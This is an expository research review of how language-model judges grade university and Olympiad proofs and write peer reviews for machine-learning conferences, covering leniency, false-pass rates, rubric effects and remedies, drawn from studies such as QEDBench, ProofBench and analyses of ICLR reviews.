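*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model judges on university-level proofs. One of its problems shows how little can separate a pass from a fail. It concerns a network of n points in which any set of exactly n/2 points has at least n/2 + αn neighbours, for some positive constant α. There are also k sets of points, each containing at least (1 − α)n points. The solver must prove that some path visits the sets in order, with one point in each.

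The usual proof keeps track of which points a path can reach. The first set contains at least n/2 points, and a path can start at any of them. If a path can reach at least n/2 points at one stage, those points have at least n/2 + αn neighbours, and the number of neighbours in the next set is at least

(n/2 + αn) + (1 − α)n − n = n/2

so the path can always continue.

However, the assumption about neighbours covers only sets of exactly n/2 points, and the reachable set may be larger. A careful solver first picks n/2 of the reachable points, then notes that including the rest can only add neighbours. Under the experts' rubric, a solver who omits this step and seems to think the assumption covers larger sets gets 0.75 out of 1. A solver who omits it but clearly has it in mind gets 0.9, which counts as a pass.

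### Seven judges and 1,300 proofs

The benchmark contains 272 problems from ten fields, at the level of late undergraduate or early graduate courses. Five language models attempted each problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight mathematicians and computer scientists with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The graders gave full credit to any complete proof, however unusual its method.

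Seven language models graded the same proofs, using a rubric written for each problem. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics, and the experts revised them to match their own standards. The table shows the three judges whose error rates Gonzalez and colleagues discuss in most detail. The approximate figures are calculated from the others.

| Grader | Proofs passed | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Wrong verdicts per 100 proofs |
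|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 21 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 26 |

Llama 4 Maverick passed three-quarters of the proofs that experts had failed. A judge that passed everything would have made about 32 mistakes per 100 proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick made only about 6 fewer. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but partly because its wrong fails offset some of its wrong passes. In every 100 proofs, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8. GPT-5.2 Pro was more accurate even though its pass rate was further from the experts'.

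Some of these errors are about how serious a flaw is rather than whether it exists. A judge that gives 0.9 to a proof that deserves 0.75 has made a false pass, and people can disagree about that boundary too. In the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs with human marks, graders agreed on pass or fail about 90.4% of the time. But coarse scores are probably not the main problem, because the most lenient judges were still lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues asked them only for pass or fail.

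A model that wrote proofs well did not necessarily grade them well. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the best solver, and experts passed 86.4% of its proofs. As a judge, though, it gave higher average scores than GPT-5.2 Pro, and its scores were further from the experts'.

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Dense notation could serve as a cue that takes no effort to notice, as essay length does in peer grading. The correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.17, so notation could account for about 3% of the variation in scores, and they may exist because good proofs contain more notation.

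Newer models have since replaced all seven judges, so these rates are a poor guide to how the best current models would grade the same proofs.

### Why judges were harsh in complex analysis

The judges were not lenient in every field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' on the 0-to-1 scale, and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 scored 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept routine steps in complex analysis without a written derivation, while judges penalise proofs that leave the derivation out.

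There may be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. The solvers did very well in complex analysis and poorly in combinatorics, so the first field offered few chances for a false pass and the second offered many. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 has the same error rates everywhere. In a field where 95% of proofs are good, it would pass

0.95 × 0.877 + 0.05 × 0.396 ≈ 0.85

and look about 10 points too harsh. In a field where 40% are good, it would pass

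0.40 × 0.877 + 0.60 × 0.396 ≈ 0.59

and look about 19 points too lenient. The judge would not have changed its standards between fields at all.

This calculation uses pass rates rather than average scores, so it can't show how much of the actual difference comes from the mix of proofs. Comparing false-pass and false-fail rates within each field would be a better test. Some fields are also small. The solvers' pass rates in combinatorics are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests the field has only about 11 problems.

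The harsh verdicts are still evidence against a simple habit of approving. DeepSeek-V3 failed about one in eight good proofs, which a judge inclined to approve whatever it reads would rarely do.

### A stricter rubric

To test whether vague instructions explain the judges' leniency, Gonzalez and colleagues had them grade everything again with a second rubric, which required them to penalise advanced theorems that the solver used without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that a judge's own standard for a good proof affects its grades more than its instructions do.

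The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experts graded only with the first rubric. A judge that followed the second rubric perfectly would have failed some proofs that the experts passed, so its grades would probably have correlated less with theirs. The two error rates are more informative. GPT-5.2 Pro's false-pass rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, while its false-fail rate rose from about 9% to 11.0%. DeepSeek-V3's false-pass rate fell from 39.6% to 35.1%, and its false-fail rate rose from 12.3% to 16.1%.

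So both judges became a little stricter with good and bad proofs alike, as judges did with the longest prompt in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. They seem to have raised the threshold for passing without becoming better at finding faults. Llama 4 Maverick was barely affected, and still passed 72.1% of the bad proofs.

### What a marking scheme adds

All the QEDBench judges had a rubric, so the benchmark can't show how they would have graded without one. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) varied whether the judge had a rubric. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts with competition experience graded the proofs from 0 to 7. When two or more experts graded the same proof, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

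Six models then graded the proofs using a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The marking scheme listed the steps that earned points, the errors that lost them and the remarks that deserved no credit. The table shows how far each model's average grade was above or below the experts', in points out of 7.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
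| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every model was lenient when it had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, and the marking scheme reduced the leniency much more than the reference solution did. A reference solution shows one way to prove the theorem, but the grader still has to decide whether a different attempt is valid and how much a gap matters. With a marking scheme, many of those decisions are already made, so taking off points requires less work.

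Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme made all six graders more generous again. The graders may have read missing steps into the attempt after seeing them in the reference, though the experiment did not test this. The experts had used the same marking schemes, so part of the improvement may come from graders and experts sharing mistakes. A language model had written the schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable.

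A marking scheme can also make a weak grader far more lenient. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models including several newer than those in QEDBench and ProofBench. They created 48 proofs by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. The models graded each proof 16 times with a marking scheme and reference solution, and 16 times with neither.

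On one proof that experts gave 0, Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.69 without extra material and gave 7 in all 16 attempts when it had material that included a marking scheme. On another, which experts gave 1, GPT-5 mini's average rose from 2.94 to 7. The researchers selected these cases as examples, and on average models agreed more with experts when they had the extra material. But in the worst cases, the graders seem to have treated the marking scheme as a list of phrases to look for. If the scheme awarded points for using a particular theorem, a proof that mentioned the theorem could get those points even if it applied the theorem wrongly.

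The proofs' origin probably contributed to this. They were altered copies of correct solutions, so they resembled the reference much more than the proofs in ProofBench did, and a grader who compared them superficially would find most of the expected steps.

### When averages agree and verdicts don't

Google DeepMind reports much closer agreement for its own grader, ProofAutoGrader, which receives a correct solution and specific grading guidelines with each proof. The average grade it gives each model's proofs correlates with the average human grade at 0.96 on an easier set of problems and 0.93 on a harder one.

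These figures measure how well the grader ranks models, and a grader can do that well while making many mistakes about individual proofs. The formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use to correct a judge's pass rate shows why. If a judge has fixed error rates, the share of proofs it passes is a straight-line function of the true share of good ones. With Llama 4 Maverick's rates, that line is roughly

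share passed = 0.748 + 0.228 × true share

The judge would give three models with true scores of 10%, 40% and 70% scores of about 77%, 84% and 91%. Given enough proofs, its scores would correlate perfectly with the true scores, even though it passes three-quarters of the bad proofs.

The example doesn't show that ProofAutoGrader makes this many errors. Ospanov and colleagues used its prompt with four other models and measured agreement on individual proofs using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most. The results ranged from 0.19 to 0.52, compared with 0.76 between the two human experts. On average, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more than a point too severe, while the other three were 1.8 to 2.9 points too lenient. The models and proofs differ from Google's, so the study doesn't directly test Google's grader, but it shows that the prompt alone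 does not guarantee accurate grades.

Whether such errors matter depends on how someone uses the grades. Even after Ma and colleagues combined several runs of their best grader, its scores were off by an average of 0.93 points. When it had to choose the best of 16 proofs, experts gave its choices 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those of a simple pass-or-fail grader and 4.62 for the experts' own. A grader can therefore be good at choosing among several attempts without being reliable enough to certify that any one of them is correct. Research on RefGrader, which grades competition problems in several steps, also reports high correlations with human grades.

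### Noticing a flaw and passing the proof

In the main QEDBench test, each judge first returned only a score, then explained it in response to a second prompt, so a fail took no more writing than a pass. The work of justifying a fail therefore can't explain the judges' leniency, but not searching carefully for errors might.

Some of the explanations suggest that graders were too generous even when they had found the fault. When a solver failed to return a proof, its submission sometimes consisted of the problem and an error message. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote that one such submission contained "no mathematical argument" but gave it 0.5, where the experts gave 0. In an analysis problem, it correctly identified that a proposed function failed the required condition across a range of cases, and again gave 0.5. Both scores were still fails.

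Gonzalez and colleagues also ran tests in which judges could write a critique before or after scoring. They report that judges often identified a substantial flaw in the critique but still gave a score that was "passing or overly generous". They give no count and do not separate passes from generous partial credit, so it is unclear how often a judge noticed a fatal flaw and passed the proof anyway.

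Saving effort doesn't easily explain, on its own, why a model would describe a fault in a proof but still pass it. Once it has described the fault, it has already done most of the work needed to fail the proof, and it doesn't face the complaints a teacher might. If it wrote the critique after the score, it may have found the fault too late to change the score, but this can't explain cases where the critique came first.

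The judge may instead have failed to see what the flaw implied. Ospanov and colleagues describe a proof about distributing cupcakes that incorrectly defined its central object, a network linking people to cupcakes. Gemini 3 Pro took off points for the definition, then gave full credit for later steps that depended on it. Its most common grade was 6, while the experts gave 0. If a proof's first step is wrong, pages of valid reasoning after it can prove nothing, but a grader that adds up points line by line will still reward them. Gemini found the error but seems to have lacked the competence to judge its consequences.

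Lack of competence poorly explains the cases where a marking scheme raised the grade to 7. Without a scheme, Kimi-K2.5 listed six major problems with the proof that experts gave 0 and called its construction fundamentally misunderstood. With the scheme, it accepted the construction as "a viable reformulation". The model could evidently find the faults, but with the scheme it had an easier task than looking for them. This is the best evidence for the effort account in these studies, as long as effort means how thoroughly a model examines a proof rather than any wish to save itself trouble.

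One of QEDBench's two accidental tests of agreeableness was a problem that asked for a proof of a false statement in algebra. Some solvers "proved" it by claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, which contradicts a standard textbook fact. The experts gave these attempts 0, but nearly every judge gave 0.9.

In the other problem, half of the statement was false, and some solvers gave a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as correct but scored it 0.75 because the problem had asked for a proof. General leniency toward solvers would have led to full marks. Deference to the problem as written better explains why judges graded a false proof leniently and a correct counterexample harshly. Two faulty problems can't show how common this deference is.

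If leniency is a trained habit, retraining should change it. Ospanov and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on artificial examples of flawed proofs with grades, leaving out the Olympiad they used for testing. With the marking scheme and reference solution, its average grade fell from 3.23 points above the experts' to 0.17 above. Its agreement on individual proofs rose only from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still poor. The training therefore removed most of the leniency without teaching the model to tell good proofs from bad ones reliably. This result fits a habit of giving high grades combined with a lack of competence at grading.

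### Sixteen sevens and an argument for every grade

Having a model grade a proof several times does little to correct leniency if the model repeats the same mistake. In one of Ospanov and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3 Pro graded a proof 16 times and gave it 7 every time. The experts gave it 5, deducting two points for an indexing error in a step with binomial coefficients. In one attempt, the model mentioned the error but called it "a minor typographical error".

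The 16 attempts were not as independent as 16 examiners would be, because the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how much its responses vary, to 0.1 to reduce randomness. All 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs, and taking the most common grade was no better than grading once.

Ospanov and colleagues' remedy makes the model argue for every possible grade. The model writes eight separate justifications, each of which assumes that a particular grade from 0 to 7 is correct. The same model then acts as a referee and rates how fair each justification is on a scale from 1 to 5, which the method converts to a scale from 0 to 1. It rates each justification once, then chooses which to rate again by comparing

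average rating + 0.25 × √(2 ln t ÷ N)

where t is the number of the current round and N is how often the referee has already rated that justification. The second term favours justifications with few ratings. At round 9 each has one rating, so this term is about 0.52 for all of them and the best-rated justification goes next. Its bonus then falls to about 0.38, which gives close rivals a better chance. After 16 ratings, the method selects the grade with the strongest record.

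In ordinary grading, a model can give a 7 without considering what would justify a 5. This method requires it to argue for 5 and for 0 as well, whatever its first impression, so giving a pass takes more work. For the cupcake proof, the argument for 0 was that a valid theorem applied to a broken construction earns nothing, and the method selected 0.

The table compares the method with taking the most common of 16 ordinary grades. Agreement is again quadratic weighted kappa.

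| Model | Average error, ordinary | Average error, rival grades | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, rival grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 | −0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 | +0.34 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 | −0.98 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.15 | +0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The method greatly reduced the average error of the three lenient models, though Qwen3.5-27B became too severe. It made little difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already severe. Kimi-K2.5 no longer overrated proofs much on average, but it still agreed poorly with the experts about individual proofs.

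The method succeeded on the proof that received 16 sevens partly by luck. The referee gave top ratings to the justifications for both 7 and 5, and the method chose 5 only because it settled ties in favour of the lower grade. Ospanov and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a proof should leave no ambiguity, but they write in their main description of the method that it breaks ties at random. A rule favouring lower grades would make any grader harsher, even one that was already harsh.

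Most of the gain seems to come from arguing for rival grades rather than from the formula that chooses which justifications to re-rate. When the referee instead rated each of Qwen3.5-27B's justifications five times, without the formula, agreement was 0.56, almost the same as with it, but this took 40 ratings instead of 16. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't yet grade a proof of a new theorem.

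### What formal proof checking settles

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids much of this judgement. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. Confident prose or a familiar theorem does not affect the result, and the program rejects a proof with even one gap. This makes the checker a binding standard for whether the formal proof establishes the formal theorem.

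Someone still has to decide whether the formal theorem is equivalent to the original problem. Gonzalez and colleagues considered using Lean, but worried that a model might prove a weaker or different statement and that they would need an expert to notice. They also found that models of the time often struggled to write formal proofs at this level, so the benchmark would have tested their programming in Lean as much as their mathematics.

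The first problem in the 2025 Olympiad shows how a small change in translation can make a theorem trivial. It asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, there is a number N such that for every odd n greater than N, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are all greater than d. If the formal version lets N depend on n, the solver can choose N equal to n. Then n is never greater than N, so the digits don't matter and the statement is trivially true. Lean would accept the proof, and a lenient reader who compared the two statements quickly might accept the translation.

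## Reviews of scientific papers written with language models

A scientific paper can be free of errors and still not be worth publishing. Machine-learning conferences ask several reviewers to judge each submission, and many of them now use a language model to polish their reviews or write them entirely. No answer key or marking scheme determines what score a paper deserves, so researchers can measure leniency only indirectly.

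### What a reviewer has to do

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) assigns about four reviewers to each paper. Each reviewer writes a summary, lists strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gives an overall rating from 1 to 10, where 6 means slightly above the acceptance threshold (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision in a metareview. ICLR accepted about 32% of submissions in 2025.

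Reviewers are volunteers. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that they had two weeks to review five papers each for the 2026 conference. A reviewer can write the summary and strengths largely from the abstract. To describe a specific weakness, they have to follow the method, check whether the experiments support the claims and perhaps search for earlier work. The authors may then dispute the criticism.

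A reviewer can also give a low score with little work, by writing that a paper is "not novel". Thakkar and colleagues report that authors at a 2023 language-processing conference flagged 12.9% of reviews for poor quality, mainly because of vague criticisms like this. A careless human review can therefore be severe or lenient, but authors are more likely to complain about a severe one. Plagiarism Today points out that an author has little reason to report an AI-generated review that is likely to be favourable.

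Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that no ground truth exists for a paper's quality and that later citations are a poor substitute. They point to a follow-up of one conference's accepted papers that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citation impact.

### Planted errors and second committees

One way to create a reference standard is to put known errors into a paper. Researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials and sent them to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 29% to 33%. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT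 compliance*.

These figures don't give a false-pass rate, because a reviewer who finds two serious errors may recommend rejection without noticing the other seven. They also don't show whether reviewers lacked time or skill. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* mentions calls for more training, but reports mixed results from trials of ways to improve reviewing.

The NeurIPS machine-learning conference has twice tested whether a second committee would reach the same decisions. In 2014 its programme chairs randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and had both judge 170 of the 1,678 submissions, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about roughly 25% of the papers. Other accounts say that one committee rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted, which sounds much worse but can describe the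 same result. If each committee accepts 22% of papers and the other rejects 57% of those, they disagree about

2 × 0.22 × 0.57 ≈ 0.25

of all papers. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the second figure was 50.6%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced about 78%. For 24 papers, the members of each committee agreed unanimously among themselves, yet the two committees reached opposite decisions.

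Like the comparison of medical examiners in the first section, these experiments measure inconsistency between committees, so they can't detect leniency that both share. The results also mean human scores are a noisy standard for judging a language model's reviews, but most of the studies below have to use them.

### A fifth of ICLR's reviews

In November 2025, the company Pangram ran its AI-text detector on about 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR allows reviewers to use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for what they submit, but having a model write the entire review may violate its code of ethics.

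Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits if people believe a high figure. However, the detector classed none of ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated. NeurIPS, which used the detector on papers submitted in 2026, cites internal and external audits that put its false-positive rate below 0.1%. The 21% figure is therefore probably not a large overestimate, and it could be an underestimate if the detector missed some reviews.

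Fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average score of about 4.4, compared with 4.1 for fully human-written ones. Emi argues that the averages would be equal if reviewers used AI only to express their own opinions, so reviewers must also be letting it judge the papers. But reviewers chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the gap may have other causes. Reviewers who know little about a topic may be more likely both to use a model and to avoid low scores, and those with a serious objection may prefer to write it themselves.

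Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, found that reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS became longer and more fluent after language models appeared. Reviewers also wrote more about a paper's contents and clarity and less about its originality and replicability, particularly if they reported low confidence. This shift fits the idea that models save reviewers effort, because a reviewer can summarise a paper without knowing the field but must know earlier work to judge its originality.

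Conferences can punish reviewers more easily for using a model than for giving a wrong score. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. Baumann and colleagues report that the organisers found that about 1% of all reviews broke this agreement and rejected 497 papers in response. Reviewers who overrated a paper without using a model faced no such penalty.

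### Nearly every paper gets a 6 or a 7

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as model-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. Most of the analysis below uses the ICLR data, because ICLR also publishes the reviews of rejected papers.

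Model-assisted reviews showed no clear sign of favouring model-assisted papers. Among the 10,945 papers that received both kinds of review, model-assisted reviews rated model-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers 0.24 points higher. The difference between these gaps could easily be chance. Without the restriction to papers with both kinds of review, the gaps were 0.63 and 0.25 points, but those averages compare different papers.

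The apparent favouritism came mostly from leniency towards weak papers. Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. When the set-aside review gave a paper 3 or less, model-assisted reviews rated it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did, but this gap disappeared for good papers. Model-assisted papers benefited from the leniency more often because they made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

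Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not for differences between reviewers who choose to use a model and those who don't. To see how a model would score papers on its own, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, review 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. It gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of how people had rated them. Since 6 is just above the acceptance threshold, GPT-4o in effect recommended accepting nearly every paper.

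| Reviews compared with human reviews of the same papers | Papers written mostly by people | Model-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model-assisted reviews | +0.24 | +0.34 |
| Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o | +1.62 | +2.25 |

People who used models were thus much less lenient than the model by itself. They may have lowered its scores, asked it to be more critical, or used it only to expand on their own criticisms. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which, because they had only the finished reviews.

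Giving a model an example paper for each score does not seem to solve the problem. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the newer GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers. For each possible score, they showed it one paper that had received that score from every human reviewer, and told it to award the score only if the new paper was at least as good. The model still overrated papers that people had rated low.

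### Harsher as an area chair

If a model simply tended to approve, it would also be lenient when writing metareviews, but the evidence for this is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that model-assisted metareviews were more likely to recommend acceptance, after controlling for average score, reviewer disagreement and research area. The coefficient was 0.214 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%.

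When GPT-4o wrote the metareviews by itself, it was much stricter than the area chairs. It read the reviews of 230 papers and accepted 44 (19.1%), whereas the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%), including all 44 that GPT-4o chose. GPT-4o's only errors were therefore rejections of papers that the area chairs had accepted.

The area chairs therefore did not simply adopt the model's decisions. They may have used models mainly for acceptances, which only require a summary of favourable reviews, and written rejections themselves because these need detailed reasons. If so, they used a model because they had chosen the easier verdict, and the model did not make them lenient. More generous area chairs may also use models more often.

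It is less clear why the same model was lenient as a reviewer and severe as an area chair. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it took the rating scale too literally. The scale labels an 8 "accept", but reviewers treat it as a very good score. A model that recommends acceptance might therefore choose too high a number and read other people's 6s as weaker support than they are. The effort account may also explain the difference, because a model has to find a paper's faults when it reviews the paper, but receives a list of them from the reviewers when it writes a metareview. The experiment did not test either explanation.

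### A raised average and a loss of discrimination

A reviewer can be generous to every paper and still rank them correctly, or give every paper much the same score. Both raise the average, but only the second makes it hard to tell which papers are good. In this example, four papers deserve scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a paper needs at least 6 to be accepted.

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D | Average |
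|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Generous reviewer | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Uniform reviewer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Generous reviewer, minus 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Uniform reviewer, minus 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Subtracting 2 corrects all of the generous reviewer's scores. It also gives the uniform reviewer the right average, but this reviewer now rejects every paper instead of accepting them all. Its false-pass rate falls from 100% to zero, and its false-fail rate rises from zero to 100%. Subtracting a different constant would not help, because this reviewer's scores contain no information about which papers are better.

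Both failures appear in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, August 2026), which had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. It used the original submissions because later versions may already have fixed the problems that human reviewers raised. The last two columns subtract a constant from each model's scores to bring its average down to the human average.

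| Reviewer | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Correlation with human scores | Accepted, adjusted | Rejected, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.18 | 3.65 | – | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.62 | 4.79 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.13 | 4.35 | 4.26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.01 | 4.30 | 4.33 |

GPT-5 scored the papers about 2.5 points too high on average but ranked them moderately well. Its scores separated accepted from rejected papers by about 0.9 points, a little over half the gap in human reviewers' scores. The other two models rated nearly everything an 8, and their scores contained almost no information about the conference's decisions.

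Stretching GPT-5's scores until the gap between accepted and rejected papers was as wide as the human one would not fully correct them. Within each group, its scores already varied almost as much as the human averages did, and stretching would increase that variation too. The comparison also favors the human scores, because the area chairs used them to make the decisions.

If the same model wrote every review, a conference that accepted a fixed share of papers could ignore the higher average score. But when only some reviews are AI-generated, the model's leniency can change how papers rank. Suppose four people would each give a paper a 4. If a model that scores papers 2.5 points higher replaces one of them, the average rises to 4.6, and the paper ranks above others that are just as good but had four human reviewers. An area chair could correct this by subtracting 2.5 from the AI score, but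 would need to know which review the model wrote and how much it inflates scores.

Even a newer model that ranks papers reasonably well may therefore make a conference's decisions less fair. Fifty papers are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but enough to show large differences between models.

### Finding the faults and scoring the paper highly anyway

GPT-5 was lenient even though it raised more concerns than human reviewers did. Fichtl and colleagues used another model to divide each review into separate concerns, and found a median of 36 in GPT-5's reviews and 11 in human ones. GPT-5's concerns included serious ones. Of the concerns that human reviewers raised, it mentioned 46% of those the researchers' system classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones.

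Much of this coverage came from the length of GPT-5's ICLR reviews, which averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human reviews. When the researchers compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 covered about as much as a typical human reviewer. Some of its other criticisms may be valid points that the human reviewers missed, but someone would have to check them.

Like some of the proof graders in the previous section, GPT-5 found faults but did not give a low score. Saving effort doesn't easily explain this. GPT-5 may have misjudged which flaws were serious enough to reject a paper, or training may have made it reluctant to give low scores. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

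Qwen3's scores barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but using a language model to judge the reviews would have hidden this problem. GPT-5 rated its own ICLR reviews 6.7 out of 7 on average, Qwen3's 5.8 and the human reviews 3.5. Fichtl and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 as both reviewer and judge may have biased the result. Like the judges without an answer key, GPT-5 also had no correct review to compare with.

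### Scores that rise when only the writing changes

Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers respond to a paper's presentation as well as its science. After a language model rewrote 60 ICLR papers without adding experiments, the papers' AI review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the 10-point scale. In their position paper, they argue that conferences should not use current AI systems to produce reviews, partly because authors could raise their scores this way.

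Some of the increase might be deserved, because clearer writing makes a paper more useful. Baumann and colleagues reply that the changes were mostly stylistic, and that the more substantial additions were mostly interpretations that the experiments did not support. AI reviewers may therefore be using style as a shortcut, as peer graders do with essay length. Human reviewers may also reward confident prose, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

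Without any rewriting, papers received an average score of 7.3 from GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.3 from people. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Fichtl and colleagues found a higher correlation for GPT-5, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the sample.

Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI-generated review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

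Factors other than judgement may explain part of this difference. Only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so most of these papers probably had more human scores than AI scores, and averaging more scores reduces noise. The area chairs may also have recognised some AI-generated reviews and given them less weight. The comparison shows that AI scores were less informative about decisions, but it doesn't measure how much worse the underlying judgements were.

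Some defenders of automated review argue that it would at least be more consistent than human review, given the results of the NeurIPS experiments. Baumann and colleagues answer that people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when an area chair combines several reviews, while models tend to make the same ones. We find this a convincing argument against replacing all the reviewers with similar models, but a weaker one against adding one clearly labelled AI review to several human ones.

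### Helping reviewers without choosing the score

At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), each paper in the main track also received an AI review. In a survey that Baumann and colleagues cite, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that people had missed. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and gave too much weight to minor issues.

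The best experimental evidence for model assistance comes from ICLR 2025, where submissions had grown by 61% in a year. Thakkar and colleagues built a system on Claude Sonnet 3.5 that gave reviewers private feedback about an hour after they submitted a review. It flagged vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewer's scores and did not suggest new faults in the paper, and reviewers could ignore it.

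The researchers randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews receive feedback. The feedback group had 22,467 reviews and the control group had 22,364. Some reviews in the feedback group received no feedback, usually because the system classed them as not needing it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that did receive feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Dividing the same revisions by all the reviews in the feedback group still gives a rate of about 22%, so the feedback prompted many of the revisions.

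Researchers who did not know which version was which judged the revised reviews more informative than the originals. Reviewers who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words, but across all reviewers assigned to receive feedback, the average increase was 14 words more than in the control group. Authors and reviewers also wrote longer replies to each other in the later discussion, and reviewers were more likely to change their scores.

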